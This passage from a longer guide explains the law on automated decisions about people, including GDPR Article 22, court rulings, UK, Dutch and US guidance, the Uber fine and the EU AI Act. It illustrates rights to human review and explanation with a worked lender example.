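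The authorities also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not a person invokes it. On this reading, the lender needs an exception before it sends its first automated refusal. If Article 22 only let people object, the lender could automate every refusal and bring in a reviewer for the few applicants who complained.

A firm may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the protections. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

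None of these exceptions obviously fits the lender. Four or five reviewers could read all its refusals, so it is hard to call full automation "necessary". A lender that promises an answer within seconds has a better argument, although it chose to make that promise. Consent has to be free, and an applicant who would otherwise go without the loan can hardly refuse. The lender could address this by offering a human decision to anyone who declines automation, as long as those applicants don't wait much longer.

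### When another firm supplies the score

Many lenders buy credit scores instead of calculating their own. The EU's Court of Justice considered this practice in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

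The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 wouldn't cover the agency. The applicant would then have to ask the lender how the agency calculated the score, and the lender usually doesn't know. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition.

The same score can therefore be a decision when one lender uses it and only information when another does. An agency can't tell whether Article 22 covers its scores without knowing how lenders use them.

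The Court did not say how much a lender must rely on the score to be relying on it "strongly". A low override rate can't show whether the lender does, because careful and careless reviewers can both produce one, so the lender needs a record of what its reviewers examined besides the score.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. PPC Land (2026) reports that the proposal would turn Article 22 into a set of conditions under which firms may automate decisions. It would also state that a firm is not barred from deciding by software alone just because a human could make the decision. The lender could then call automation necessary even though it could hire four reviewers.

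The proposal has not changed Article 22 so far. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the proposed change to the article. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Two summaries of that position, Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), list several amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. In late November, negotiations still depended on the European Parliament adopting its own position.

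### The UK's more permissive rules

The UK loosened its version on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions. Most firms no longer need an exception before they let software make a significant decision alone. Under Article 22C, *Safeguards for automated decision-making*, they must still give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

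Two restrictions remain, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Decisions that use sensitive data need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. A firm also cannot automate a significant decision on the legal basis of "recognised legitimate interest", which covers a list of purposes approved in advance by law.

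A UK lender could therefore send all 3,000 refusals without a reviewer, provided that applicants can reach one afterwards. Protection then depends on applicants asking for a review. If 15% of the 240 wrongly refused applicants eventually get a correction, as in the cost calculation, the safeguards help 36 of them. Reviewers who catch half of the errors before the letters go out would help 120.

### What regulators count as meaningful

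The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), groups the factors in meaningful intervention under people, technology and design, process, and governance. In the release, the authority also warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome.

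Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation draft from that March, says a human reviewer has to consider all the relevant data, including facts the software never had. For example, software might treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when a person would notice a misplaced comma. It might also mark down a warehouse worker for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. If the reviewer can't take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated. The lender therefore also has a legal reason to show its reviewer the bank statements.

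The draft also describes an insurance claims intermediary that tells its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Even if those staff read every file, they aren't free to disagree. But the Dutch authority doesn't assume that more human judgement is always better, because reviewers have their own biases.

In the UK, the ICO says the person should review every decision before the firm applies it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO considers those decisions solely automated. By contrast, an HR manager who reviews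 attendance data before deciding to issue a warning is meaningfully involved.

These criteria come from a draft dated 31 March 2026. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, final guidance was expected that summer and a statutory code no earlier than 2027, so firms should check the current wording before relying on the draft.

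Firms easily overestimate how involved their staff are in automated decisions. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. Inside Privacy reports that many of these employers said their tools supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved.

The table applies the two regulators' criteria to the lender's refusals.

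| Arrangement | Refusals a month that someone examines first | Refusals that probably count as solely automated |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, with every file read | 3,000 | 0 |
| Approval without reading | 0 | 3,000 |
| Veto window, one supervisor | About 750 | About 2,250 |
| Approval of low-confidence refusals only | 600 | 2,400 |
| Monthly audit of 5% | 0 | 3,000 |

The legal test for meaningful human involvement differs from the distinction between approval and supervision. For example, a supervisor might read all 150 of the day's refusals before the letters go out at five o'clock, with the power to stop any of them. This is supervision, because the letters go out unless she acts, but her involvement probably counts as meaningful because she examines every case in time to change it. If she is absent, however, the letters still go out, and those refusals are solely automated. Requiring approval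 is therefore the safer way to stay outside Article 22.

Human review can meet the criteria even if it catches few errors. The ICO's list contains no minimum catch rate, and even the experienced NHS readers overlooked most of the cancers that the AI missed.

### How genuine approval removes a right

If a person is meaningfully involved, the decision falls outside Article 22, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens confirms. The applicant therefore loses the rights under Article 22 to human intervention and to contest the decision. UK law has the same effect, because Article 22C applies only to decisions that are solely automated.

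The 120 wrongly refused applicants whom the lender's reviewers miss each month therefore have no right under Article 22 to have their refusals reconsidered. If the lender had lawfully automated the refusals under the contract or consent exception, all 240 wrongly refused applicants would have had that right.

This rule leaves the 120 applicants without the right in Article 22, even though human review has already failed to protect them. The rule can reasonably be defended on the ground that Article 22 exists to put a person between the software and the outcome, and these applicants have had one. Someone refused by a bank clerk before scoring software existed had no such right either, but that clerk was not subject to automation bias.

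The rule also gives firms a reason to exaggerate their reviewers' role, since meaningful involvement exempts them from both the prohibition and the safeguards. Exaggerating is risky because, if a regulator finds that the reviewers were rubber-stamping, the lender will have made thousands of prohibited decisions and denied people their safeguards. Offering every refused applicant a review avoids the second problem and also helps the 120.

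The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 narrows the gap for consumer loans by giving consumers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. The directive does not cover business loans, so a self-employed applicant borrowing to replace her work van may still depend on Article 22 of the GDPR. The GDPR's separate rights to see and correct personal data apply whether a person or a system made the decision.

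### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. The case began in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained in 2020 on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the Dutch authority's findings on incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and made the deactivation permanent if the ratings stayed too low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were inactive. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough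 about the automated decisions. It says Uber has since stopped the violations.

According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in both the fraud and the ratings cases. The authority therefore did not need to decide how much involvement would have been enough. An earlier Dutch case, described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, came closer to that question. Four Uber drivers challenged deactivations that followed fraud alerts, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in those decisions.

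Uber disputes part of the new findings. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Uber also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that a person reviewed those cases before any permanent deactivation. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that, according to Uber, the practices ended in 2021 for the fraud suspensions and in 2022 for deactivations based on ratings.

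Even if Uber won the argument about permanent deactivations, it might not be cleared, because the authority considers the temporary ones unlawful too. For the temporary ones, Uber would have to show that a person was involved, that losing access for a short time was not significant, or that an exception applied. Even a brief suspension can matter a great deal to a driver who lives on the week's fares.

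Uber also calls the fine disproportionate and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions. PPC Land notes that the authority has not published the number of drivers affected, so outsiders can't yet judge the fine by the number of people harmed. The authority calculated the fine from turnover, and it comes to about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

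The case limits the earlier advice to block suspicious payments first and review them later. A platform may have good reason to stop suspected fraud immediately, but suspending a worker's account also stops her wages. Before automating such suspensions, the platform needs an exception under Article 22 and a reviewer the worker can reach quickly. An EU directive on platform work adds a separate right to human review.

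### What the AI Act adds

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act concern human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and filtering job applications. The oversight rules were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the AI part of the EU's omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Society for Computers & Law reports that the EU adopted this part on 29 June 2026. Because the rules cover only AI, a lender whose staff wrote a simple points table may fall outside them, but Article 22 of the GDPR still applies if the table alone decides who gets a loan.

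Article 14 mainly concerns how the provider designs the system. People must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. This last requirement may achieve little by itself, because general warnings have a poor record.

Article 26 requires the lender, as a deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and stop using it for as long as the system may present a serious risk. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Six months is short for reopening old decisions. If an audit finds a fault that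 began eight months earlier, the lender may have deleted the records it needs to identify the first applicants affected.

Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision, though one part of Article 14 comes close. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Because this approval requirement is a special rule, it supports Baum and Laux's view that the act's ordinary form of oversight is supervision.

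The lender therefore has to check its process against both laws. It might satisfy the AI Act by having a trained supervisor who can stop the system, yet still breach Article 22 by issuing 2,250 refusals a month that no one has read. If reviewers examine every file, Article 22 no longer covers the refusals, but the lender still needs someone to monitor the whole system.

### California, Colorado and South Korea

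California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology that apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the European ones, but a Californian firm may automate the decision if it gives notice and lets people opt out. Instead of the opt-out, it can often offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Much of a lender's data falls outside these rules because a federal financial privacy law already covers it.

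Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, took another approach. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in an important decision, even if a person also took part. Someone who received an unfavourable decision could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. An applicant whom the lender's reviewer had failed could therefore have asked for another review. But legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 before it took effect. The duties now in force may differ from the 2024 text, so a lender there should check the current statute.

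Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The firm must then generally set the decision aside or have a person make it again. The right to refuse does not apply if the firm relied on consent, a legal requirement or a contract. This probably excludes most loan applicants, but they can still ask for an explanation.

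## Requests for information: telling people what was decided and why

A refused applicant may need four things: notice that software made the decision, the data it used about her, the reasons for the outcome, and a way to challenge it. A firm can provide one without the others. For example, a lender's privacy notice might mention automated decisions while its refusal letters give no reasons. Explanations did little to help reviewers catch errors, but an applicant can make better use of an explanation because she knows her own income.

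### When each piece of information is due

Under the GDPR, a firm must tell people that it will automate a decision, usually when it collects their data. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. This matters most when the data come from a source few people would think to ask about. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority examined 29 debt collectors and found that they use AI and information from social media to estimate whether people can pay.

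After the decision, anyone can request a copy of their data, and the firm normally has a month to reply. The Dutch authority considers that this data includes scores the firm calculated itself, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), which describes the authority's April 2026 draft on explanation.

Regulators differ on whether people should have to ask for the reasons behind a decision. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) says that under the Dutch draft, firms should describe their general method in advance and explain an individual decision on request. In the UK, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also a draft, requires firms to give people information about the specific decision without being asked. It recommends that firms also explain at that point how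 to challenge the decision.

| What the person needs | Before the decision | With the decision | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of automation | Required in the EU and UK | Part of the UK explanation | Confirmation |
| The data used | Types of data | UK draft: the data that mattered | A copy of the person's data |
| The reasons | How the system generally decides | UK draft: reasons for this outcome | Dutch draft: reasons for this outcome |
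| How to challenge | A general statement of rights | UK draft: the steps to take | The same steps |

Suppose one in ten of the lender's refused applicants asks for reasons, and wrongly refused applicants are as likely to ask as the others. Only 24 of the 240 wrongly refused applicants would learn why the lender refused them. Sending reasons with every refusal would reach all 240 and add little work, since the software already logs the reasons.

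The Dutch authority planned to publish its final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

### A €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the EU's Court of Justice settled much of what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what the firm had to tell her.

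The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the firm had used and why they led to the result, so that she could contest the decision.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the value CK received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The list would have helped her check whether the firm was telling the truth. But the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A firm also can't use the system's complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

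An explanation that is easy to understand may still be hard to verify. CK could have received a clear account of her score without being able to tell whether it was true. She has a separate right to see her data, which helps, but the data don't show how the firm used them.

Trade secrets make checking even harder. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The firm doesn't make the final decision on what to withhold, but the person may have to complain before anyone else reviews it.

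### Two replies to one applicant

Suppose the lender lawfully lets its software refuse loans alone. An applicant earns €1,400 a month from a part-time job and about €900 from freelance work, but the system counts her irregular freelance earnings as zero. It requires a score of 600, calculated as

score = 450 + 0.1 × monthly income − 0.2 × monthly debt repayments + 10 × years since the last missed payment

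She repays €250 a month and missed a payment two years ago, so her score is 450 + 140 − 50 + 20 = 560. A useless reply would read:

> Thank you for your application, which our system has assessed carefully. Unfortunately, your score was too low and we may be unable to offer you a loan at this time.

This gives her nothing to check. Even "may" is a problem, because she needs to know whether the lender has refused her. The Dutch draft cites an Amsterdam court ruling that such words are too unclear for an explanation. An adequate reply would read:

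> On 12 March our software refused your application for a loan of €6,000. No employee reviewed it first. The main reasons were your income and a missed payment two years ago, which a credit agency told us about. We used an income of €1,400 a month, taken from your bank transactions between September and February. We also used your debt repayments of €250 a month. We would have granted the loan if your recorded income had been €1,800 a month and everything else had been the same. If you apply again, we will use the rules in force on that day, which may differ from those we used on 12 March. If a figure is wrong or incomplete, or you disagree with our decision, you can reply to this letter or call the number above, and you can send us documents. An employee with the authority to change the decision will review your application and answer within one month. You can also complain to the data protection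 authority.

She can now see that the €1,400 figure leaves out her freelance income. If the system had used her full income of €2,300, she would have scored 650 and received the loan. The reply also gives the details the ICO says a loan applicant might need, including the period the data covered and the risk factors the system identified.

### Working out what would have changed the result

The applicant was 40 points short. Each extra euro of income adds 0.1 points, so she needed 40 ÷ 0.1 = €400 more. Each euro of debt repayments subtracts 0.2 points, so repaying €200 less would also have been enough.

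Many systems are too complicated for this kind of division. Instead, software can test altered copies of the applicant's file and look for the smallest change that turns the refusal into an approval. To compare changes in different factors, it can divide each one by the amount that factor typically varies between applicants. If *x* is the applicant's figure for a factor, *x′* the altered figure and *s* the typical variation, the software looks for an approved file with the lowest total of

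|x′ − x| / s

across all the factors. If income typically varies by €1,000 and repayments by €200, an extra €400 of income counts as 0.4 and a €200 cut in repayments counts as 1. The software would report the income change. If repayments typically varied by €600, cutting them would count as only 0.33, and the software would report that instead. Both statements are true, so the lender should mention both if the applicant could realistically make either change.

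Some changes that would have led to a different decision are impossible to make. The applicant would also have received the loan if she had missed her payment six years ago instead of two, but she can't change that. The lender can leave such changes out of its advice, though it should still test for them because they may expose discrimination. PPC Land describes a Finnish man who asked why software had refused him a loan. He learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish, which was very useful for a complaint even though he couldn't act on it as advice.

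A statement can also become misleading when the lender changes its system. Suppose the applicant raises her recorded income to €1,800, but the lender has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 620. She scores 600 and is refused again. The lender could avoid this by honouring its statement for a few months. It also needs to keep the old version of the system, because the new one would wrongly show that she had needed €2,000 when she first applied.

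A correct calculation can still lead to bad advice if the data is wrong. The applicant might try to earn another €400 a month when she already earns enough, so the reply has to show the income figure and its source. If a reviewer had confirmed the refusal, the letter would also need the reviewer's reasons, because the calculation would explain only the software's part in the decision, and the reviewer might have refused the loan even at €1,800.

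The Dutch authority says no current technique seems to explain the most complex systems well enough. It expects a firm to find out whether it can explain a system's decisions before using the system. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't count as an explanation. A model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 can point out that 3 × 3 = 9, which supports the answer but doesn't show how the model reached it.

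### The reasons US lenders must give

US lenders have to give reasons for refusing a loan whether a person or software made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally must notify the applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the regulation, it is not enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

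One method the regulation's official commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 170 points for income, −50 for repayments and 30 for time since a missed payment. The refused applicant has 140, −50 and 20, so her principal reasons are income and the missed payment. Her repayments score matches the average, so it is not a principal reason, even though lower repayments would have got her the loan. The principal reasons show where she compares badly with successful applicants, not necessarily what would have changed the result.

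The commentary still lets a lender name a factor in these notices without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so "income" alone could be enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. But she might still not learn that the lender had ignored her freelance earnings.

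### Explaining decisions that involved a person

The GDPR right that CK relied on concerns decisions made by software alone. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output even when a human is involved, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

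The 120 applicants whom the lender's reviewers wrongly refuse each month could therefore ask how much the score affected their refusal, but Article 86 doesn't entitle them to a new decision.

It is unclear whether they can use Article 86 yet. It applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date for the act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The European Union postponed the rules for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but this moved only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026), so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. The lender might also rely on the act's exemption for existing systems whose design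 has not changed significantly.

The wording supports the 2026 date, and a lender that answers requests now won't have to win a dispute over the date. For consumer loans, the right to human intervention in the revised Consumer Credit Directive also includes a right to an explanation.

### Gaming the system

Some firms worry that people will exploit an explanation to get a result they shouldn't. This concern is reasonable when the system relies on something easy to fake. A job applicant who learns that software counts certain words in a CV can add them without becoming any better at the job.

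People can also compare their letters. Each statement of what would have been enough gives them one point on the boundary between refusal and approval. The lender's formula has three factors, so they could work out the whole boundary from three sufficiently different points.

The concern is weaker where the firm checks the facts. An applicant who pays off debts to improve her score has become a safer borrower, which is what the lender wanted. Knowing the formula doesn't help her lie about her income if the lender checks it against her bank statements.

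Under the Dutch draft, a firm may limit an explanation if it can point to a concrete risk of manipulation, but it can't withhold the explanation entirely. It must say that it has limited the explanation and why, and tell the person how to complain. For example, a bank could say that it blocked a payment because of an unusual series of transfers, without revealing the amount that triggers a block.

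The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* likewise says that employers don't have to give candidates details that would help them game the system, but should explain how they use a tool, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist. If the lender followed the same advice, it would have to tell applicants that about 8% of its refusals are wrong.

### Whether people know what they can ask for

Many people don't know that they can ask for a human to step in. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,480 Dutch adults, conducted in April 2025 for the country's data protection authority. Respondents saw a list of rights, and 37% did not know that they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, while 89% knew that they could ask what an organisation does with their data. The list also included a made-up right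 not to be "treated by a computer", which 37% thought was real.

People recognise a right on a list more easily than they remember it after a refusal, so the gap in practice is probably larger. Only 15% of the people invited completed the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

People also often don't suspect that software was involved. Only 39% of respondents thought that algorithms probably explained repeated rejections by large employers, and only 36% thought so for a housing applicant who was never invited to a viewing. The housing example came from a real case in which a man requested his data and discovered that software had excluded him after miscalculating his income.

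In the same survey, 19% of respondents said that an organisation had made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain it. The question wasn't limited to automated decisions. Of these people, 39% had not complained to anyone. Within that group, 31% did not know that they could complain and 27% did not know where or how. The last paragraph of the adequate reply gives this information.

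The ICO's findings on recruitment suggest that employers' notices often don't close this gap. One employer said in its privacy policy that screening "may be automated" but didn't explain what tool it used or how the tool affected decisions. Some employers sent candidates to the software supplier's privacy information instead of their own. The ICO found little evidence that employers explained the logic of their systems, and none that they gave information about accuracy. Many firms seemed to think that a general privacy notice also met their duty to explain individual decisions.

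Some participants in the ICO's discussions doubted that the public would understand "meaningful" information. That doubt is reasonable if the information describes how a complex model works, but most applicants can tell whether a letter states their income correctly.

Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The ICO couldn't determine why. Some candidates presumably accepted the result, but others may not have known that they could object. Employers that tell candidates they can object also need someone to deal with the replies. One employer used a chatbot to interview candidates and decide who went through to the next stage. The employer's emails explained the decision and mentioned the right to human intervention, but it had no process for handling requests.

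## Requests for help: reaching a person who can act

The lender has written to the freelancer whose earnings the system ignored, telling her she can reply, call or send documents. Doing so only helps her if she reaches an employee who can change the decision, and firms can lose people at every step before that.

### Three kinds of help

She might need help using the service, for example because the website rejects her bank statements as too large. Any employee can deal with that, and often a chatbot can too. She might want to give her side of the case by sending invoices that prove her freelance income. Or she might want human intervention, which means a new review by someone with the authority to change the refusal.

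In UK law, *Safeguards for automated decision-making* treats the right to put your side and the right to human intervention as separate. The ICO's draft guidance notes that people may in effect use both whenever they challenge a decision, so the lender shouldn't make the applicant choose between them, but it must provide both. If it files her invoices and nobody reopens the case, she has put her side without getting human intervention. A reviewer who reopens the case without seeing the invoices will probably confirm the refusal. The ICO wants the reviewer to consider both the original data and whatever the applicant adds.

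Meta may have let users appeal moderation decisions without giving them a proper chance to explain their side. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not effectively challenge these decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). RTÉ reports that the appeal process did not appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence.

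### From first contact to a named person

The first obstacle is the contact channel, especially a chatbot that offers no way to reach a person. Spain's Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) requires large companies and providers of basic services, such as energy, transport and post, to connect customers to a person on request. According to the law firm Monlex, companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, and a bot should let customers switch to a person at any point from the start. La Moncloa's *Parliament approves the Customer Services Law* (2025) describes the version that the lower house passed in November 2025, which requires firms to answer 95% of calls in under three minutes on average and deal with complaints within 15 days.

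A Spanish lender follows financial rules first, and the new law applies only where those rules leave gaps. For financial services sold online or by phone, an EU directive gives consumers a separate right to reach a person. According to the European Parliament's summary, if a chatbot or similar tool explains a contract, the consumer can ask for a person free of charge during business hours before signing. After signing, the right covers only justified cases. Linklaters' *EU Directive on distance marketing of financial services* gives 19 June 2026 as the date these rules start to apply, and Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes the Irish version. The right helps someone understand a loan on offer, but it probably doesn't help the freelancer, because after a refusal there is no contract to explain.

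Next the lender has to check who she is, or it might send her bank details to a stranger. People give up at this step if they have to resend a passport or log in to an account the firm has suspended. An application number and a code sent to the phone number on file would usually be enough.

Someone at the firm has to recognise what the customer is asking for. She is more likely to write "you've got my income wrong, can someone look at this?" than to cite Article 22. Spanish law usefully treats a statement that a product or service was defective as a complaint, whatever the firm calls it internally. It also requires the firm to give the customer a reference number and a written receipt, which should spare her from explaining everything again on each call.

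Sorting by urgency can save people a lot of money at little cost to others. Suppose a lender's reviewer clears ten cases a day and 50 applicants are waiting, each losing €5 a day. The next applicant to join the queue needs a loan to repair the van she works from, and loses €100 a day. If she waits her turn, she loses €500. If she goes first, the other 50 each wait a tenth of a day longer, which costs them €25 in total. The lender only knows about the van if it asks what the delay is costing her.

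The request can still fail if it reaches staff who can read the file but not change it. Jake Moffatt bought two full-price Air Canada tickets in November 2022 after a death in the family, because the airline's chatbot had wrongly suggested that passengers could claim the bereavement discount afterwards. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November and was still emailing the airline in February, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. That might help later passengers, but Moffatt still had no refund. Anyone at the lender who accepts that a refusal looks wrong should be able to change it, or pass it directly to a named colleague who can.

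The last step is the reply. The ICO's draft gives firms one month to act, and two more if the request is complex or the person has made several. The firm must tell the person about any extension, and explain why it is needed, within the first month. An automatic message saying "we have received your request" only acknowledges the request. If software closes the case after sending one, the request goes unanswered while the applicant thinks she has succeeded.

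Small losses at each step add up. Suppose 100 of the 240 wrongly refused applicants ask for a review, and each of the six steps loses 10% of those remaining. Then 53% (0.9⁶) get through all six. If reviewers correct about two-thirds of those cases, 36 people get a loan, which is the same 15% of the 240 that the earlier cost comparison assumed. Halving the losses at each step would raise the number of loans to about 50, even if the reviewing did not improve.

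### Pausing the decision during the review

A correct review can still come too late. A driver who earns €100 a day and waits two weeks for her platform to lift a wrongful suspension loses €1,400. She would have lost nothing if the platform had let her keep working during the review. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber says its drivers can dispute deactivations, but a dispute procedure alone doesn't replace the income they lose while they wait.

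Wrongful suspensions may be common. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Texas survey in which nearly a third of platform workers had lost access to an account because of an algorithm's decision, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures may not apply outside Texas, but they make it hard to assume that a suspended worker has probably done something wrong.

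Pausing also lets people who did break the rules carry on. If *p* is the share of suspensions that are wrong, *L* the average loss to a wrongly suspended person during the review, and *F* the average harm that a rightly suspended person would do in that time, a pause is worth it when

p × L > (1 − p) × F

If L is €1,400 and 40% of suspensions are wrong, the platform should pause suspensions unless the correctly suspended drivers would each do more than about €930 of harm. If only 10% are wrong, the limit falls to about €156. A fraudster who can empty an account in an hour would do more harm than either limit allows, and allegations of assault shouldn't be decided by a formula.

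Often the firm can pause part of the decision. A bank that suspects fraud could block transfers to new recipients while letting the customer receive her salary and pay her usual rent. A platform could let a driver work but hold back the disputed payment. If even a partial pause is unsafe, the firm should review the case within hours, because the customer bears all the harm from the delay.

Under Spain's Law 10/2025, if a customer complains about the reason for suspending a continuing service, the company can't suspend it until it has sent a reasoned decision on the complaint. So a customer who disputes a bill would normally keep the service during the dispute. The rule has exceptions for safety and for sectors with their own rules.

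A pause helps people less when they are asking for something they don't already have. A lender can't sensibly pay out a loan while it decides whether to grant it. But it can keep the application open and honour the interest rate it advertised that day, and an employer can leave a vacancy unfilled for a few days.

### Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Its Article 11 applies to decisions that an automated system has "taken or supported", so, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also helps workers when a person made the final decision.

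The worker can ask for an oral or written explanation, and the platform must give her access to a contact person she can discuss the facts and reasons with. This person must have the competence, training and authority to do so. But because the role is to discuss and clarify, a platform could arguably comply by appointing someone who can't change anything. The worker or her representative has to request a review separately. Another article protects her from retaliation for complaining.

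For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing to pay for work, the platform must give written reasons without being asked. If it suspends a driver on 1 March, for example, it must give her written reasons even if she does not request a review until 12 March.

| What the platform must do | Latest date under the directive | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Give written reasons | The day the decision takes effect | 1 March |
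| Put right a decision that infringes her rights | Two weeks after the platform adopts the decision | 15 March |
| Reply to her request in writing, with proper reasons | Two weeks after it receives the request | 26 March |

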